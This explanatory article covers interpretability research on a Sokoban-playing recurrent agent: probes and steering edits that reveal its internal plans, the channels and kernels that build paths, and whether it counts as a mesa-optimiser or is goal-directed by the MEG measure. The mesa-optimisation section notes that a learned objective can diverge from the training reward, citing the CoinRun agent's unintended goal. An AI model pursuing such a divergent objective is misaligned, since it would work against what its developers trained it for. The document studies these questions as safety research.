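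The researchers gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after a run had ended.

A linear probe then predicted each label from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The team scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it predicts that label. The probe on the last layer scored an average of 0.85 over the five possible labels for the agent's own steps, compared with 0.23 for a probe on the raw contents of the square. With a patch of 3 × 3 squares as input, the scores were 0.90 and 0.46. The raw board is an easy baseline because a few squares contain little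 information about a route through the rest of the level. The gap shows that the network has combined information from elsewhere on the board, but not that it uses the result.

When the researchers drew the predicted labels as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, but a longer one replaced it because the short one would have blocked a corridor. These are selected examples from purpose-built levels. In a broader test of 1,000 runs, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of each run, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks.

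### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by editing them. To change the plan at a square, they used the probe's coefficients for the new label as a steering vector at that square. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the unedited agent takes the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the direction that leads along it. The edit succeeded only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. The table gives success rates in per cent. The control used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

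| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes a box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control rates varied widely between random probes, and some were surprisingly high. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route makes the agent less likely to use it. The trained vectors still have a clear advantage, except for pushing boxes after an edit to layer 1, where the advantage is smaller. Each column is based on 25 hand-made levels, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200.

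The edit contains only the first step of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. This is therefore better evidence of planning than the patch that caused π0.5 to replay a recording. However, the edit succeeded partly because it also blocked the short route. When the researchers left that part out, success fell, especially for walking.

### What extra time adds

If the agent searches step by step, harder problems should take it longer. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which one box is beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box is at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box aside first.

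The agent solved at least half the levels with corridors of length 2 without any extra time. To solve at least half, it had to stand still for one move when the corridors were of length 4, two moves for length 10 and three for length 14. In another set of 200 such levels, it solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it.

Editing a layer of the network could replace the extra time. The researchers marked the corridor entrance as a square that the agent would step onto, as if its backward search had already reached it. The agent could then solve levels that it otherwise failed, although this depended on which layer they edited. Extra time matters less in ordinary levels, where *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% improvement in the solve rate when the network processes the first image ten times.

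The readable plans and the benefit from extra time both appeared within the first 50 million of the 250 million training steps, and they increased together. Many abilities improve early in training, so this timing is weak evidence that one depends on the other, much weaker than the evidence from the edits.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent, trained for 2 billion steps, and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 20 each represent future box movements in a single direction, and 10 represent future movements of the agent. A high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The team calls these 59 channels "path channels". The remaining 37 mark things such as target squares, select the next move or have no clear meaning.

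Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

The researchers also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. The researchers argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent channels score lower than the box channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

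Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the moves after that. The network can therefore plan to push one box to the right across a square now and another box down across the same square later.

Kernels, the small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares, extend the paths. With only two directions, right ($R$) and down ($D$), a simplified version of the input to the box-right channel at row $r$ and column $c$ is

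$$z_R(r,c) = e_R(r,c) + \alpha\,[h_R(r,c-1) + h_R(r,c+1)] + \beta\,[h_D(r-1,c) + h_D(r,c+1)] - \kappa\, h_D(r,c)$$

Here $h$ is a channel's current value and $e_R$ is the input from the board, which is positive beside boxes and targets and negative at walls. The term with $\alpha$ extends a straight path both forward and backward. A box that goes right from the previous square arrives here and can keep going, and a box that will go right from the next square has to reach that square first. The term with $\beta$ adds turns. In the trained network the straight connections are stronger than the turning ones, so paths run straight where they can. The last term makes directions compete for the same square. The real network spreads these connections over many channels and gates, and only the short-term channels compete.

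### One board, step by step

The board below is invented and has a single box. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. More walls surround the grid.

```
      1  2  3  4  5
  1   A  .  .  .  .
  2   .  B  .  #  .
  3   .  .  #  .  .
  4   .  .  .  T  .
  5   .  .  .  .  .
```

The next table follows two channels in idealised form, with squares given as (row, column). In the real network the stages overlap.

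| Stage | Box-down channel | Box-right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and the target | (2,2) and (3,4) become positive | (2,2) and (4,3) become positive |
| Extend | forward from the box to (3,2) | forward from the box to (2,3), backward from the target to (4,2) |
| Prune | the wall at (2,4) removes (3,4) | the wall at (2,4) removes (2,3) and weakens (2,2) |
| Compete | (2,2) remains | (2,2) disappears |
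| Finished plan | (2,2), (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |

The path to the right looks possible until it reaches the wall at (2,4). The wall puts a negative value in the box-right channel, and the connections that extend paths backward now carry that value back towards the box. This is how the network drops a bad route. Here it keeps the agent from pushing the box right to (2,3), where the box would be stuck permanently because the agent would have to stand on a wall to push it left or up.

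At (4,2) the box could continue down or turn right. The straight connection favours down, but the path extended backward from the target also supports right, so the planned path turns right.

Other channels then turn the box's path into steps for the agent. To push the box down, the agent must stand above it at (1,2), so it first moves right. Further channels pick out the move at the agent's square and copy it across the grid, where the output layer uses it. The solution takes seven moves.

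Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these mechanisms. To test pruning, they found cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes. When they removed the connections through which down and right compete, two equally good paths both stayed active.

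Understanding the kernels also let the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on a zig-zag level larger than 15 × 15 its paths faded before they connected. The researchers strengthened the connections that maintain the hidden state by a factor of 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25. For example, if each square passed on 90% of its value to the next, only about 20% would be left after 15 squares. Strengthening the connections by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the path would no longer fade.

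Four more networks trained from different random starts developed path channels and similar kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions had developed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, an ordinary image network without the DRC's memory, so planning may not depend entirely on the DRC's design.

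### A learned method for a given end

The designers specified the goal of the search, though they did not program the search itself. The target squares have their own colour in the image. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the agent with a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. On the small board above, the seven-move solution would earn $1 + 10 - 0.7 = 10.3$.

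The targets work much like a goal input, since their positions differ between levels and the backward paths start from them wherever they are. Bush and colleagues also show examples of the agent planning another route when a wall appears during a run. The agent therefore does well on both parts of the working test of goal-directedness.

None of this requires the network to have a goal of its own. The edits that made the agent take a longer route changed its path, but the researchers counted them as successful only if all the boxes still reached the marked squares. A more informative edit would write a false target into the channels that mark targets. If the agent then pushed a box to that empty square, those channels would represent where its plans should end. But like the edits to the maze network's cheese channels, this would move the goal without replacing it with a different one.

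The network does depart slightly from what its reward favors. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a good planner should prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. It completed both and chose the longer. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Its choice seems to depend on how soon and how strongly a path connects, not on the path's length. In normal play all paths start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first and the network rarely chooses a longer one.

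### Is the agent a learned optimiser?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching.

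Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through network parameters. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective only has to produce good results in training, so it can differ from the reward, as the CoinRun agent's goal did. Calling an unintended goal a mesa-objective also implies that the goal is represented somewhere in the network and guides a search.

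Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC agent is a mesa-optimiser. The evidence that the agent searches is good. Its network holds several candidate routes at once, extends them, discards some and acts on the one it selects. Edits to the network at each of these stages have the expected effects.

The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The researchers compare the path channels to a learned value function because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger path. But the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, and the preference for short routes comes from how paths grow. No separate part of the network is known to rate finished routes. Whether the agent's objective counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly one reads the term. Stronger evidence would be a component that scores routes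 and can be edited to redirect the same search to a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search makes a system pursue a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave the inside of the network out of account. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form the set $\Pi_U$, which ranges from incompetent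 to perfect pursuit of $U$. The measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. It states how much better the best of these policies predicts the behaviour than a uniform guess does.

In the researchers' example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

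The result depends on which outcomes $U$ can refer to. In a Sokoban version of the example, a target replaces the cheese and the agent always pushes a box to the target's side. MEG is then 0.69 if $U$ depends on whether the box is on the target, but 0 if $U$ depends only on whether the box ends up on the left or the right, because the box goes each way half the time and no fixed preference predicts it. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness can be fully measured only when the instruction is among the variables.

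On the small board above, each of the seven moves in the solution is the only best move. With four actions to choose from, an agent that always makes the best move has a MEG score of $7 \ln 4 \approx 9.7$ for the goal of finishing the level quickly. That would be strong evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but a table listing the right move for every position would score the same, so MEG cannot show that the DRC agent plans. It also cannot distinguish "boxes on targets" from "boxes on coloured squares" if the two coincide in every situation tested, because it measures behaviour only in those situations.

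MEG is also hard to compute for large problems, and the researchers' own experiments used a 4 × 10 grid. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to the definition. It also finds problems with methods that look for goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For the DRC agent, Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns how the network arrives at its moves, while MEG measures how well a particular goal predicts them.

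### Prediction built into robot policies

Several robot policies from 2026 also predict the future, but their designers trained them to do so. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts a representation of what the cameras will observe and uses it to choose actions. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) is a world action model. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) compares training with such added prediction targets to training on actions alone, with the same total amount of training. If a probe found predictions of the future in any of these policies, it would mostly be detecting what the policy was trained to predict.

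A test for learned planning would need a policy trained only to output actions. Researchers could probe the policy for places the gripper will reach well after the current action chunk ends, then edit its representation of one of those places early in the run. If the arm took a new route through the edited place and still completed the task, that would resemble the Sokoban result. An accurate probe would not be enough to show planning, because future positions are also easy to predict when a policy has memorised one movement per task.
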